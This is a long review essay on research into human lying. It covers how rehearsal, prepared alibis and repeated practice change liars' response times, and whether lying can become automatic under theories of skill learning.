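Jeffrey Walczyk and colleagues at Louisiana Tech University have proposed a theory of how having an answer ready changes lying. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying lying to questions* (Walczyk, Roper and colleagues, 2003) described two main steps in lying, deciding to lie and constructing the lie. The later activation-decision-construction model adds an earlier step, in which the question brings the true answer to mind, usually automatically. The person then decides whether to lie and, if so, holds back the truth and constructs a false answer that is plausible and fits what they have already said.

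A more recent version adds the effort of acting sincere. Verschuere and in 't Hout point out that their offenders didn't have to decide to lie, because a computer told them when to, and didn't have to look honest in front of anyone. The offenders' delay on instructed lies must therefore have come from the true answer coming to mind, constructing the lie, or both.

Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, explain how rehearsal alters these steps. A rehearsed liar remembers to lie instead of deciding to, and recalls an answer instead of constructing one, adjusting it slightly to the situation. For example, a person asked "Where were you on Friday?" with no story ready has to think of a place, consider whether anyone could have seen them elsewhere, and check that the answer agrees with the rest of their account. If they prepared a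 story, they did all this earlier, and the question cues them to recall "at home".

On this account, the true answer can still come to mind, and a prepared liar may have to set it aside. If the theory is right, a prepared answer should therefore help most with questions that have many possible false answers and least with yes-no questions.

Walczyk and colleagues think that a little rehearsal can leave lying as demanding as before, or even make it more demanding, while extensive rehearsal can make it easier than telling the truth. People retrieve familiar truths automatically, but they may have to search their memory for a lie they have only just learned.

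### Three minutes with the questions

In *Eye Movements and Other Cognitive Cues to Rehearsed and Unrehearsed Deception* (2013), Walczyk, Griffith and colleagues tested the theory with a staged theft. They had 138 students attend an interview for an invented job. Halfway through, the interviewer left the room, and the students searched her desk and stole any money they found, as instructed. The students later answered recorded questions aloud, as quickly as possible, while keeping eye contact with another experimenter.

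One group of students told the truth about the theft, and another lied about it without preparation. A third group also lied, but first had three minutes to prepare answers with the nine relevant questions in front of them. All three groups answered some general questions truthfully.

| Average answer time | Truth tellers (44) | Unprepared liars (47) | Prepared liars (47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, yes-no questions | 471 ms | 513 ms | 461 ms |
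| Theft, questions with more possible answers | 638 ms | 881 ms | 767 ms |
| General questions with more possible answers (all truthful) | 670 ms | 634 ms | 715 ms |

The groups did not differ significantly on the yes-no questions about the theft, where a liar has nothing to invent. On the other theft questions, unprepared liars took 243 ms longer than truth tellers, and prepared liars took 129 ms longer. Preparation seems to have removed about half the delay, and only where people had to choose among several false answers, as the theory implies.

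Unprepared liars were significantly slower than truth tellers, but prepared liars did not differ significantly from either group. The published figures give a 95% interval of about −30 to 290 ms for the prepared liars' delay, so three minutes of preparation may have removed all of the delay or none.

Walczyk and colleagues obtained a clearer result when they subtracted each person's time on the general questions to adjust for individual differences in speed. By this measure, prepared liars were significantly faster than unprepared liars, by 195 ms, and not significantly slower than truth tellers. But the table shows that only 114 ms of this difference came from faster lies. The other 81 ms came from the prepared liars' slower truthful answers to the general questions.

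The correction is fair if the prepared group happened to contain slower people. But the students may have been slow because they were keeping a set of lies in mind, in which case the correction counts a slowdown caused by preparation as a benefit. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also measured the students' pupil size, which increases during mental effort, but found no significant difference even between truth tellers and unprepared liars, so that measure can't show whether preparation saved any effort.

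The same laboratory had published two experiments in 2009, with 96 and 99 students, who answered questions about parts of their lives such as their studies and previous jobs. Walczyk and colleagues reported that students told rehearsed lies faster than unrehearsed ones and contradicted themselves less. Answer times separated liars from truth tellers only after the researchers adjusted for differences in people's general speed. Lying was hardest about well-practised truths and easier about recently learned ones.

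The students had three minutes with the questions, so they could both choose their lies and rehearse them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of any benefit came from choosing the answers and how much from rehearsing them.

### A false alibi that reversed the usual delay

In *Lying upside-down* (2017), Foerster and colleagues gave 44 participants a false alibi without asking them to rehearse it. Each participant went alone into a room with a letter of instructions, drew a triangle and a circle on a sheet of paper, tore it in half and hid the pieces. The letter then told them to keep this secret and to pretend that they had used the computer and a USB stick to email a file. After reading this alibi, they went to another room for questioning.

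Participants answered ten questions on a computer about what they had done in the first room and ten about ordinary matters, such as whether they had crossed the street that day. One colour meant they should answer honestly, and another meant they should give the opposite answer. They simply followed the colours on the ordinary questions, but on the questions about the room they had to behave as if the alibi were true.

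| "Did you send a file?" (part of the alibi, but untrue) | Answer | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Colour for an honest answer | Yes | A lie |
| Colour for the opposite | No | The truth |

The researchers analysed results from 36 people, after excluding eight who got at least half of one type of answer wrong. Lies were slower (d = 2.31) and less accurate than truthful answers on the ordinary questions, but faster (d = 1.87) and more accurate on the questions about the room. In a second experiment, 38 people answered by sliding a finger across a tablet. When they told the truth about the room, their fingers veered towards the alibi answer on the way to the truthful one. Usually the reverse happens, and people veer towards the truthful answer when they lie.

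Fradera (2018), in *Cognitive approach to lie detection rendered useless by made-up alibi*, wrote on the British Psychological Society's website that a prepared false alibi seems to be enough to make reaction-time tests ineffective. But the delays in this study may have come from having to give the opposite answer, rather than from lying or telling the truth. Participants told the truth about the room only when a colour signalled that they should give the opposite answer. They were slower when giving the opposite answer on both sets of questions, by roughly the same amount. Foerster and colleagues had themselves found in 2016 that most of the effects of switching between lies and truths came from negation.

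The participants seem to have worked from the alibi and reversed it when they needed the truth. This shows that people can adopt a false story as their starting point after reading it once. But someone who confesses in an interrogation does not have to work out the opposite of an alibi. Comparing lies about the room with truthful answers to the ordinary questions would be more informative, since people gave both under the colour for honesty. The published statistics imply that the alibi lies were slower. But this difference doesn't measure the effect of lying alone, because people without an alibi also took longer to answer the questions about the room.

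A third experiment, with 44 people, tested whether the alibi answer had become the first to come to mind. The researchers placed the word YES or NO above and below each question, as Debey and colleagues had done. On the ordinary questions, people were faster when the flanking words gave the true answer. On the questions about the room, the flanking words made no significant difference. If the alibi had replaced the truth as the default, people should have been faster when the flanking words gave the alibi answer. Another 44 people did the same things in the room but had no alibi to defend. They were again faster when the flanking words gave the true answer, and they were slower to lie than to tell the truth, as is usual.

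Foerster and colleagues suggest that people may have needed some time to retrieve the alibi, and the flanking words had lost their influence by then. Alternatively, a question about the room may still have brought the truth to mind, but people then suppressed it automatically. In either case, the alibi had changed how people answered without simply replacing the truth.

The experiment casts doubt on one use of reaction times in court cases. In 2008, researchers tested a woman convicted of poisoning her child. She took longer to give answers that agreed with her accusers than answers that agreed with her own account, and the researchers regarded this as support for her innocence. But a guilty person who has denied the crime for years might show the same pattern.

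### Stories memorised the night before

Longer rehearsal may change which parts of the brain people use to lie. Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues (2003), in *Neural correlates of different types of deception*, scanned people's brains while they told two kinds of lie. One kind came from a false version of a real experience that they had memorised beforehand. For example, someone who had driven to Florida on holiday might say they had flown to California. They made up the other kind on the spot, and these lies were not part of any story.

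The memorised lies produced more activity in the right anterior frontal cortex than the spontaneous ones. The anterior cingulate, which many researchers think helps to monitor conflict, was consistently active only during the spontaneous lies. This fits the idea that a rehearsed liar recalls an answer and has less conflict to deal with. But the memorised lies also formed a coherent story, unlike the spontaneous ones, and belonging to a story might itself reduce conflict. The results also don't show which kind of lie took less effort overall, because each kind produced more activity in a different region.

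Morgan, LeSage and Kosslyn (2009), in *Types of deception revealed by individual differences in cognitive abilities*, followed this up by measuring how long people took to begin an answer. In their first experiment, 34 people had to lie coherently about a holiday and a job, using a memorised story for one and inventing lies for the other as they went along. They also took nine short tests of abilities such as attention, working memory and reasoning. Scores on different tests predicted the delays for memorised and spontaneous lies, which supports the view that the two kinds of lie depend on different mental processes but does not show that either kind is easier.

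Morgan and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Greene and colleagues in which people gave a prepared lie more quickly than a truthful answer, while spontaneous lies and truths did not differ in speed. This comparison can favour the liar, because an honest person who hasn't thought about the question may need a moment to search their memory. To find out how much effort lying itself takes after rehearsal, researchers would have to let truth tellers prepare too. Morgan and colleagues came closer to this by having participants review and discuss their true stories as well as the false one just before the test.

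### Planned lies across many studies

Two meta-analyses also connect planning with faster lies. Brennan and Hutchison report that DePaulo and colleagues (2003) found a significant difference in response time between unplanned and planned lies (d = 0.20). The effect is small; if response times are normally distributed, an average unplanned lie would be slower than about 58% of planned ones. Sporer and Schwandt (2006) compared studies on six characteristics and found that the amount of preparation had the largest effect on response time. They concluded that liars hesitate because lying is mentally difficult, not because they are emotional.

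The effect of 0.20 may be too low, because many older studies timed answers with stopwatches. But studies that give people time to prepare may differ from others in what people lie about or how much they have to say. Few experiments have varied rehearsal directly. In 2007, Sporer and Schwandt wanted to examine its influence on non-verbal signs of lying but "found too few studies that had manipulated this variable" to make a useful comparison.

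Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, lists preparation as one of 13 factors that affect whether lying is harder than telling the truth. Burgoon accepts that lying usually takes more effort when other things are equal, but argues that they often aren't. Someone who has spent the day gambling instead of working can answer "How was your day?" with a quick "fine", but will find it much harder to explain why they missed four phone calls. A doctor may find it easier to offer a dying patient false hope than to give the true prognosis.

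These examples make it hard to treat the effort of lying as one thing that preparation reduces. A ready answer helps little if someone was only going to say "fine", but it could make the explanation about the phone calls much easier. Burgoon also notes that using a ready-made lie still takes work, since the liar has to judge whether the other person is suspicious and try to appear normal. Most reaction-time tasks don't involve this work, so they can't show whether preparation makes it easier.

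### Questions the liar did not foresee

A prepared answer helps only if the interviewer asks the question it answers. The review by Walczyk and colleagues describes a theory by Sporer and Schwandt in which liars build their stories from real memories and general knowledge of how events usually go. A question about a detail outside the story puts a heavy load on working memory, because the liar has to invent the detail and keep it consistent with everything else.

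*Drawing on Liars Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (2012) discusses the idea that liars plan their stories around actions and people, such as going to a basketball game with friends, and don't think about who sat where. If an interviewer asked them to draw the scene, they would have to make up the seating on the spot.

Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, measured how much such questions slow people down. They randomly assigned 60 university students to answer as themselves or pretend to be someone else, with 30 in each group. The liars had five minutes to memorise 11 details of a false identity, including a name, date of birth, address and phone number. After some arithmetic, they had to recite the details correctly before the interview could begin, and a few needed a second attempt.

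The interviewer asked 36 questions in a mixed order. Twelve were control questions, such as what month it was, which the liars also answered truthfully. Another 12 asked for memorised details, such as the person's month of birth. The other 12 required people to work something out from those details, such as the person's zodiac sign. The researchers timed each response from the end of the question to the first meaningful word of the answer, ignoring any "umm".

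| | Honest group | Liars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to answer** | | | |
| Control questions | 0.82 s | 1.21 s | 0.39 s |
| Expected questions | 0.77 s | 1.36 s | 0.59 s |
| Unexpected questions | 1.72 s | 5.90 s | 4.18 s |
| **Errors out of 12** | | | |
| Control questions | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Expected questions | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Unexpected questions | 0.87 | 4.67 | 3.80 |

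The liars' delay was about seven times as long on unexpected questions as on expected ones. They also got 39% of the unexpected questions wrong, compared with 7% in the honest group. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), liars rated the expected questions 1.61 and the unexpected ones 2.87, while the honest group rated them 1.26 and 1.99. A computer model used the times and errors to classify 59 of the 60 people correctly, mistaking one honest person for a liar.

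The liars took 0.59 s longer than the honest group to answer expected questions, even after rehearsal. But they were also 0.39 s slower on the control questions, which they answered truthfully, so about two-thirds of the delay was not specific to the false answers. That part may have come from switching between lies and truths, from being careful, or from keeping the false identity in mind. The remaining 0.2 s probably came from giving the rehearsed lies themselves. Its 95% interval, roughly calculated from the published figures, is 0.05 to 0.36 s. The experiment had no group that lied without rehearsal, so it doesn't show how much time the memorising saved.

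Liars took longer than honest people to answer unexpected questions partly because they knew the information less well, not only because they had to invent lies. Someone who has memorised a false date of birth has to work out the matching zodiac sign, since the researchers counted any other sign as a mistake. An honest person simply remembers their own sign. People who had memorised a friend's details and answered truthfully on the friend's behalf might have been slow as well.

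This also limits what an interviewer could conclude from such a delay. The liars had known their new identity for only a few minutes, whereas someone who has lived under a false name for years has probably learned the matching zodiac sign and would no longer need to calculate it. An honest person might also hesitate over a question about their own life that they had never considered, and the honest group took more than twice as long over the unexpected questions as over the expected ones.

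### What rehearsal costs

Rehearsal lets liars do much of the work before they are questioned. Burgoon points out that whether researchers find lying harder can depend on whether they look at a single sentence, a whole interview or a series of interviews. In the staged theft, the prepared liars spent three minutes preparing for nine questions, or about 20 seconds on each. On the questions with more than two possible answers, they then lied about a tenth of a second faster than the unprepared liars. Including preparation, they spent far more time on lying, but the interrogator saw only the answers.

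A detailed story takes much longer to prepare. Morgan and colleagues first asked each participant for one-page descriptions of a real holiday and a real job. On the day before the experiment, an investigator telephoned and helped the participant invent a false version of one of the two, asking about missing details. Half an hour later the participant received a transcript to memorise before going to sleep, and was advised to visualise the events. The next day the participant recited the story, and the investigator prompted them if they left anything out. This preparation was for 11 questions, each with a one-word answer. A suspect working alone would have no one to point out gaps in the story.

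The liar must also remember the story and keep it consistent with the true parts of their account. In the staged theft, prepared liars contradicted themselves an average of 0.59 times, unprepared liars 0.34 times and truth tellers never, though the difference between the three groups fell just short of significance (p = .055). Walczyk and colleagues suggest that the students had prepared lies about the theft without considering how these would fit their other answers. Prepared liars also used the most words, averaging 3.6 per answer on the questions with more possible answers, compared with 1.5 for truth tellers. So preparation may make a lie quicker to begin but easier to notice in other ways.

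Liars can reduce the mental effort by changing as little of the truth as possible. Melis and colleagues cite research showing that liars prefer to use real events when they can. They also cite a case study in which nearly a third of police suspects gave a false identity, mostly by altering their name. Someone who changes only their name has to memorise just one detail, and can truthfully answer an unexpected question about their zodiac sign.

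## Whether practised liars learn to lie or only to press a different key

Memorising a false date of birth before an interview is clearly preparation for lying, but pressing a key marked "other" each time your own name appears on a screen may not be practice at lying. The experimenter has told participants to do this and knows their real names, so they are not deceiving anyone. They choose between only two answers, and the same few items keep coming back. With enough repetition they might learn which key goes with which item, as they could learn to press one key for circles and another for squares. Psychologists call this stimulus-response remapping, and it could shrink the lie effect without making anyone a better liar.

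Some of the difficulty of lying in these tasks also appears in tasks without deception. When Foerster and colleagues had people answer for an imaginary person who had done the opposite of what they did, switching had much the same effects as it did in people told to lie. Debey and colleagues took the idea for their flanking words from a 1977 experiment by Seymour. People saw a season's name in coloured ink and had to name the season opposite to the one that matched the colour. If the ink was yellow, for summer, the correct answer was "winter", and people gave it more easily when the printed word was SUMMER than when it was WINTER. They seem to have worked out the matching season first and then reversed it, as liars seem to do with the truth.

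Being told to lie may also make lying look harder than it is. In two experiments, Williams and colleagues compared instructed lies about the colour of a square with lies that people chose to tell. In the first, with 19 people, lies took 64 ms longer than truths when the answers were instructed, but only 3 ms longer when they were chosen. In the second, with 22 people and an on-screen reminder of their choice, the differences were 94 and 62 ms. The gap shrank mainly because people told the truth more slowly when they had chosen to do so. But some delay probably remains when people act on their own initiative, since *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* extends the reaction-time evidence from instructed lies to cheating that people started themselves.

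### Three accounts of what people learn

Suppose Maria has spent an hour denying her name by pressing an "other" key that is always on the right. She may have learned to press the right key when she sees MARIA. She may have become faster at setting the truth aside, whatever the question. Or she may have begun to believe, in some sense, that she is not Maria. The table shows what each change would mean for her later answers.

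| What practice changed | Lies in answer to new questions | Practised lies with new answer keys | Return to truth-telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key she presses for an item | No faster | No longer faster, and perhaps slower because the old key gets in the way | Slower on practised items, if the keys are the same |
| How fast she sets the truth aside | Faster | Still faster | As fast as before |
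| What she believes | Faster only if the lie follows from the false belief | Still faster | Slow or wrong on practised items, whichever keys she uses |

These changes could also occur together. A person who sets the truth aside faster may not be suppressing it more strongly. *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception* describes an experiment in which Verschuere and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a brain region associated with holding back responses, but people still lied as well as before. Maria might instead have become quicker at turning a true answer into its opposite.

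In the 2012 experiment by Van Bockstaele and colleagues, practice did not carry over to other questions, which fits a learned key press better than a general skill. But in the picture experiments by Pfeuffer and colleagues, changing the keys hardly mattered when people lied about an object once and told the truth about it once, so they had not simply learned a link between the picture and the key.

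In the three-session study by Vendemia and colleagues, the delay in lying stayed constant, and the key for each lie probably kept changing. We would expect this constant delay if practice mainly teaches key presses, but equal practice at telling the truth could also explain it.

### What catch trials can rule out

Catch trials, in which people have to take a word such as "agree" literally, guard against participants simply swapping the meanings of the keys instead of lying. Scheuble and Beauducel included 18 catch trials in each block of 108 trials.

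Such trials work reasonably well against people who swap the keys throughout a block, if researchers check the results and exclude them. The trials work less well against people who swap them for only part of a block, because 18 reaction times are too few to show a brief change of strategy. A participant could also swap the keys for everything except the catch words. Remembering the exception would take some effort at first but become easier with practice, so the lie effect might shrink.

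Catch trials do even less to prevent memorised answers. Maria can remember that the right key means "other", pass every catch trial, and still answer "other" to MARIA without considering whether it is her name. The training by Hu and colleagues used only six items and two catch words, each probably shown about 45 times. Participants could have learned which key to press for each of the eight words and ignored their meanings.

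Catch trials show only that people have read the catch word and know what the keys mean, not that they compare the other items with the truth. Suchotzki and colleagues nonetheless count catch trials among the features that guarantee attention to what an item means.

*Reaction time measures in deception research* (Suchotzki and colleagues, 2013) suggests that this could affect the size of the delay. It compared two kinds of conflict in people who had committed a mock crime or only intended to. In the first task, the feature that determined the correct response also caused the conflict. In the second, people responded to a different feature, such as colour, and the critical information was irrelevant to the task. Conflict slowed people more in the first task. This was still true in a second experiment that replaced colour with a feature of the item's meaning, so having to read for meaning did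 not make the two effects equal.

Someone who has memorised which key to press for each item no longer needs to consider whether the item is true. Practice may therefore make the truth irrelevant to the task, and the 2013 results suggest that the truth would then delay responses less. The study did not train anyone, so it can't show whether practice has this effect.

Researchers could make catch trials more demanding by using many different words, such as "mine" or "stranger", instead of repeating the same two. They could also change the positions of the answer labels from trial to trial. Moving the labels would prevent people from learning which key to press for each item, but they could still learn which answer to give.

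### Practice at giving the opposite response

People might learn to set aside the first response that comes to mind even if they never practise lying. Mazzuca and colleagues took this idea from the Simon task, in which people press a key according to a feature such as a shape's colour and ignore its position. They are faster when the shape appears on the same side as the correct key. In one experiment, this advantage fell only from 22 to 14 ms over 1,800 practice trials. But when people first practised pressing the key on the opposite side from each shape, the advantage shrank, disappeared or reversed.

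Mazzuca and colleagues tested whether such training would also help people lie. Their 64 students judged 72 sentences, such as "Bees produce ricotta" and "I'm in Australia", after seeing the word "lie" or "truth" for one second. They did this twice. In between, one group did 150 trials of opposite-side key presses, while the other three did a different task or rested. The groups that did a training task used the same two keys for it as for the sentences.

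The lie effect fell by 192 ms after the opposite-side training and by an average of 109 ms in the other three groups. The 83 ms difference has a 95% interval of roughly −100 to 265 ms, so the training may have had no effect on lying.

The model that Mazzuca and colleagues preferred shows a significant interaction (p = .023), but that interaction doesn't isolate the change in the lie effect. Comparing that change across four groups requires three degrees of freedom, and the published test has seven, so it must also include other differences between the groups. A follow-up comparison found that the opposite-side group differed from the others (p = .008), but it appears to compare response times in general, and this group was somewhat faster overall.

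The training contained no sentences, so if it did help, it cannot have done so by teaching participants to link sentences with keys. Mazzuca and colleagues suggest that the new links between positions and keys remained active during the second test. But the sentences appeared in the centre of the screen, so it is hard to see how those links would help. A general readiness to reverse the first response seems more plausible.

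The improvement in the other groups is also hard to explain by remapping. Each round had as many trials as sentences, so people had little chance to learn a key for each sentence. They may have become more familiar with the instructions and with reversing their answers.

Mazzuca and colleagues also describe a 2009 study by Osman and colleagues that tested the opposite direction and found that people did better on Stroop trials with conflicting colour words after practising lying. This too suggests that practising lying can improve something more general than the response to a particular item. But Förster found that lying was no easier just after people had dealt with a conflicting colour word, so the evidence for a shared skill is mixed.

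### Whether people come to believe the lie

In Live Science's *Practice Makes the Perfect Liar*, Hu suggested a more radical change, saying that the trained participants "learned that this is not me and the fake identity is me". This could mean their beliefs had changed, or only that they had learned how to sort the items.

The training group's truthful answers make a change of belief unlikely. In the second round, this group told the truth only about 9 ms more slowly than the group that had received the instruction without practice. People who had come to doubt their own name should have slowed down more. The small difference is also evidence against a strong link between each name and a key, which should have slowed truthful answers too. However, the block contained about 15 truthful answers to each item, so participants could have relearned the correct keys early on, and an average over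 the whole block would hide the initial slowing.

Beliefs about childhood seem easier to change. In *Fabrication inflation increases as source monitoring ability decreases* (Polage, 2012), people tried to convince researchers that invented childhood events had happened to them. Afterwards, their belief in these events was more likely to have increased than their belief in events they had not lied about. The increase was related to how often they lied and how uncomfortable lying made them feel. It was also more common when people had invented the lie in an earlier session instead of on the day of the final rating. Polage's explanation is that people can remember the details of a story but forget where those details came from.

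Telling a lie may do more than preparing it to make the liar believe it. In *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, Polage (2017) asked 45 students to rate events from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). Two weeks later, their ratings had risen by 1.27 points for events they had told a lie about and by 0.62 points for the others. Preparing a story in writing made no significant difference. Polage chose events rated as close to 2 as possible, so even after the increase the students still thought, on average, that the events had probably not happened.

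Other studies found less sign of such a change, or even the opposite. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes research in which people generally believed less in an event after lying about it, and only 10–16% believed in it more. Noticing the effort of inventing a story may help people remember that it is false.

In the most demanding test, *Adopting a fictitious autobiography* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020), 40 people took on the identity of Robin Miller, a fictional business student. They practised the role daily for a week, using acting techniques and a journal. After a week's break, they tried to convince an interviewer that they were Robin. Another 39 people wrote and talked about their own childhoods. Both groups rated three childhood events that belonged to Robin's story or fitted it, such as getting stuck in a tree.

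| Average rating (1 = definitely happened, 8 = definitely did not) | Robin group | Own-childhood group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the role-play | 5.73 | 5.93 |
| After the interview, with the Robin group still in character | 3.61 | 5.54 |
| Straight afterwards, with everyone answering as themselves | 5.82 | 5.61 |
| About a year later (40 people in total) | 5.64 | 5.65 |

The Robin group gave Robin's answers while in character and returned to their own as soon as the researchers asked for them. Two weeks of pretending to be someone else clearly didn't produce a new set of beliefs. The data favoured no difference between the groups over a difference by about four to one, though they don't quite exclude a small change. The 95% interval extends to an increase in belief of about 0.7 points, roughly the effect Polage found in 2017.

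Fast false answers are poor evidence that someone believes them. In the 2017 experiment by Foerster and colleagues, participants with a false alibi answered from it faster than they told the truth, although they had torn up the drawing shortly before. A change of belief is most plausible for events that people are unsure about and least plausible for their own name.

Williams and colleagues speculate, without having tested it in their experiments, that someone who often lies in answer to the same question may come to suppress the truth within long-term memory, before it reaches conscious thought. That person would almost "forget" the truth but could still recall it if they had a reason to. This would fall between consciously suppressing the truth and believing the lie.

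### Whether the key presses still count as lying

Williams and colleagues also defend simple laboratory tasks against the objection that nobody is deceived. Their participants knowingly produced falsehoods, and almost all lies involve one. Guilt, fear and an audience may make a real lie harder, but the liar still has to give an answer they know is false. Researchers can therefore learn something about lying in general from a task that isolates this step.

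This is a good defence of the lie effect in people who have not practised. It is less convincing after hundreds of repetitions, because a participant who has learned to press the right key for MARIA may no longer be thinking about what is true, which is the step that made the task relevant to lying. Williams and colleagues also accept that people can knowingly produce a falsehood without lying, for example when both parties know it is false, as they do in most of these experiments.

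But learned responses can also occur outside the laboratory. A suspect who has said "at home" fifty times may give that answer without thinking about the truth, and it is still a lie. Practice in an experiment is useful for an interrogation only if people learn an answer, rather than just a link between a word and a finger movement.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

None of these experiments tested the same people on new questions, new keys and a return to truthful answers. To do so, researchers could first measure everyone's lie effect on a large set of personal questions. One group would then repeatedly lie on some of them, always using the same keys. A comparison group would give the same answers with the same keys, but on behalf of an imaginary person for whom they were true. If both groups improved equally, intending to lie would have added nothing to the training.

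Afterwards, everyone would lie and tell the truth equally often about the practised questions, questions that follow from the practised lies, and unrelated matters. They would answer with the original keys, with the keys reversed, and aloud.

If practice made lies faster only on the practised questions and with the original keys, people would have learned key presses. If lies on those questions were also faster with new keys and in speech, but lies on new questions were not, people would have memorised answers. Faster lies about unrelated matters would suggest that people had become better in general at setting the truth aside or reversing it. If people had come to believe their lies, they should also be faster at telling lies that follow from the practised ones, and find the truth harder to give in any form. Memorised answers could also make people slower to tell the truth, so the researchers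 would need to ask them afterwards what they believed, and pay them for correct answers.

The flanking words used by Debey and colleagues could show whether the truth still affects how people lie after training. If people have memorised the false answer, they should lie faster when the flanking words give that answer than when those words give the true one.

The groups would probably need hundreds of people. The researchers should also look closely at the first few answers after training, since people would begin to learn new responses as soon as the test started.

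## Whether deceiving can become automatic, and a five-day test with basketball fakes

According to one influential theory of skill, any task becomes automatic through memorising answers. If so, the participants whom Hu and colleagues trained for 15 minutes, and who then denied their own names almost as fast as they admitted them, had taken an ordinary first step towards automatic lying, even if they had only memorised which key to press. How much further anyone could go depends on how far practice can overcome an older habit, and on whether lying in real life gives people the right kind of practice.

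### What psychologists mean by automatic

People do an automatic task quickly and with little effort. They may start it without intending to, and they find it hard to stop. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) gives the example of someone who is driving a guest to a restaurant, becomes absorbed in conversation and ends up at the office. The driver followed the familiar route without effort but lost some control over where they were going.

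Psychologists used to explain all these marks by assuming that an automatic task needs no attention. Such a task would be fast because it wouldn't have to wait for attention, and hard to stop because people control their actions by directing their attention. But Logan cites experiments in which attention still limited tasks that seemed automatic, and argues against defining automaticity by pairs of opposites such as "effortful" and "effortless".

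Everyday behavior can also have some marks of automaticity without the others. Most people can recite their phone number quickly and without effort, but they can easily stop halfway. Someone who bites their nails without meaning to isn't doing it especially fast.

The practice experiments on lying mostly measured speed and errors, so they can't show whether lying gained the other features of an automatic process. To test for effort, researchers could give trained liars a second task and see whether it slows their lies more than their truthful answers. To test how hard a lie is to stop, they could unexpectedly ask trained liars for the truth and count how often they lie anyway.

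Lack of intention is harder to apply to lying, because a false statement is only a lie if the speaker means to deceive. But a liar can form that intention once, at the start of an interview, and then give each false answer without deciding again, just as a driver chooses a destination without thinking about every turn of the wheel.

### Practice with the same response every time

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, argue that a task becomes automatic only with consistent practice, in which an item always calls for the same response. They had people memorise up to four characters and then look for them in a rapid series of displays. When a letter could be a target on one trial and a distraction on the next, the task was hard and became much harder with more characters to remember or search. When the targets were never distractions, the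 number of characters made almost no difference.

In that comparison, the consistent targets were digits among letters, which are easy to tell apart anyway. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore trained four new people with letters only, always taking the targets from one half of the alphabet and the distractions from the other. On each trial, they memorised four target letters and then watched 20 two-letter displays, each lasting a fifth of a second. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they detected rose from just over half to about 90%. For roughly the first 600 trials they kept repeating the four letters to themselves, but later they only glanced at them.

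After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the two sets, so people had to look for the letters they had learned to ignore. Their detection rate fell below its level at the start of training. They had originally needed about 900 trials to reach 90%, but after the swap they needed about 2,100.

Lying about a familiar fact resembles the task after the swap. People have given the true answer to "Is this your name?" consistently for most of their lives, and lying requires the opposite answer. If the comparison holds, lying should start out harder than a new task and take longer to learn. Someone who made the lie automatic should then have trouble telling the truth. The participants trained by Hu and colleagues had little such trouble, so their lies had become fast but probably not automatic in this sense.

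### A race between stored answers

Logan explains automaticity by memory. Beginners work out each answer with a general method, as children first add numbers by counting, and each time they store a separate memory of the question and its answer. When the same question comes up again, they start recalling all of these memories while also starting the general method, and they use whichever answer comes first. With more practice they have more memories to draw on, so the first answer tends to come sooner, even though no single memory becomes faster to recall.

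Suppose, using invented numbers, that recalling any stored copy of a lie takes at least 400 ms, plus a random excess that averages 200 ms. The excess follows an exponential distribution, so short delays are more common than long ones. With four copies in the race, one of them is four times as likely to finish in any given millisecond after the first 400, so the average excess is a quarter as long. With *n* copies, the expected time is 400 + 200/*n* ms.

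| Stored copies of the lie | Expected time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 ms | 200 ms |
| 4 | 450 ms | 50 ms |
| 16 | 412.5 ms | 12.5 ms |

Going from one copy to four saves 150 ms, while the next 12 copies save only 37.5 ms. This is a simple case of the power law of practice, in which gains are large at first and smaller later. Logan writes the law as *a* + *bN*^(−*c*), and here *a* is 400, *b* is 200 and *c* is 1. The exponent *c* sets how fast people learn. In Logan's simulations it ranged from about 0.16 to 0.55, so the gains came more slowly than in this example. The last column shows Logan's prediction that answer times also become more uniform, at the same rate as the excess over *a* shrinks.

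Someone who has answered "Where were you?" with "at home" 16 times still has no stored copies of a lie about what they ate there. They have to work that lie out with the general method, perhaps by recalling the true answer and finding a substitute. After they tell it once, they have one stored copy, with an expected recall time of 600 ms.

The true answer poses a problem for this account because people have stored far more copies of it than of the lie. If 1,000 copies of the truth raced on equal terms against 16 copies of a lie, the truth would win about 98% of the time. Logan's theory partly solves this problem because each copy also records the goal the person was pursuing, so people can choose to use a retrieved answer only if it suits their present goal. But Logan also assumes that when people see a familiar item, they recall whatever they have associated with it, so the truth may still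 come to mind. If setting it aside takes time, some of the lie effect could remain even after a great deal of practice.

Rickard (1997) tested Logan's theory with invented arithmetic problems and found that people relied entirely on memory by about the 60th time they saw each problem. Their learning was highly specific to those problems, as Logan predicts. But their answer times followed one curve while they were calculating and another once they were remembering, rather than a single power curve, which counts against Logan's version of the race. The participants trained by Hu and colleagues had also told 60 lies about each item before their second test. The tasks are too different to treat 60 as a general threshold, but the similar amount of practice makes memorised answers a plausible explanation of their speed.

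### What the theories predict about lying

Both theories predict that people get faster at a lie if they always tell the same one, and that the benefit won't carry over to other questions. That fits the 2012 experiment by Van Bockstaele and colleagues, where only practised lies seemed to stay easier, although the evidence was weak. It also fits the large reduction that Hu and colleagues found. Logan's theory makes it less surprising that their short training worked, because six items are easy to remember and each came up dozens of times. Search tasks can take thousands of trials to become automatic, but they often involve many more items.

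The theories differ more over experiments in which people both lied and told the truth about the same items. Shiffrin and Schneider's theory implies that such practice should achieve little. That fits the three-session study from 2005, in which the delay stayed constant, better than the 2026 experiment on personal plans, in which it fell by a quarter. Logan's theory allows for more improvement, because copies stored while lying could help whenever the person intends to lie again. Shiffrin and Schneider could reply that the instruction to lie is part of the item, so that "this plan, when lying" always required the same key. Their theory makes no firm prediction until researchers settle what counts as an item.

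Neither theory explains the temporary benefit of frequent lying. Stored answers should have helped only with the questions that people always lied about, and that benefit should not have vanished as soon as the proportion of lies returned to half.

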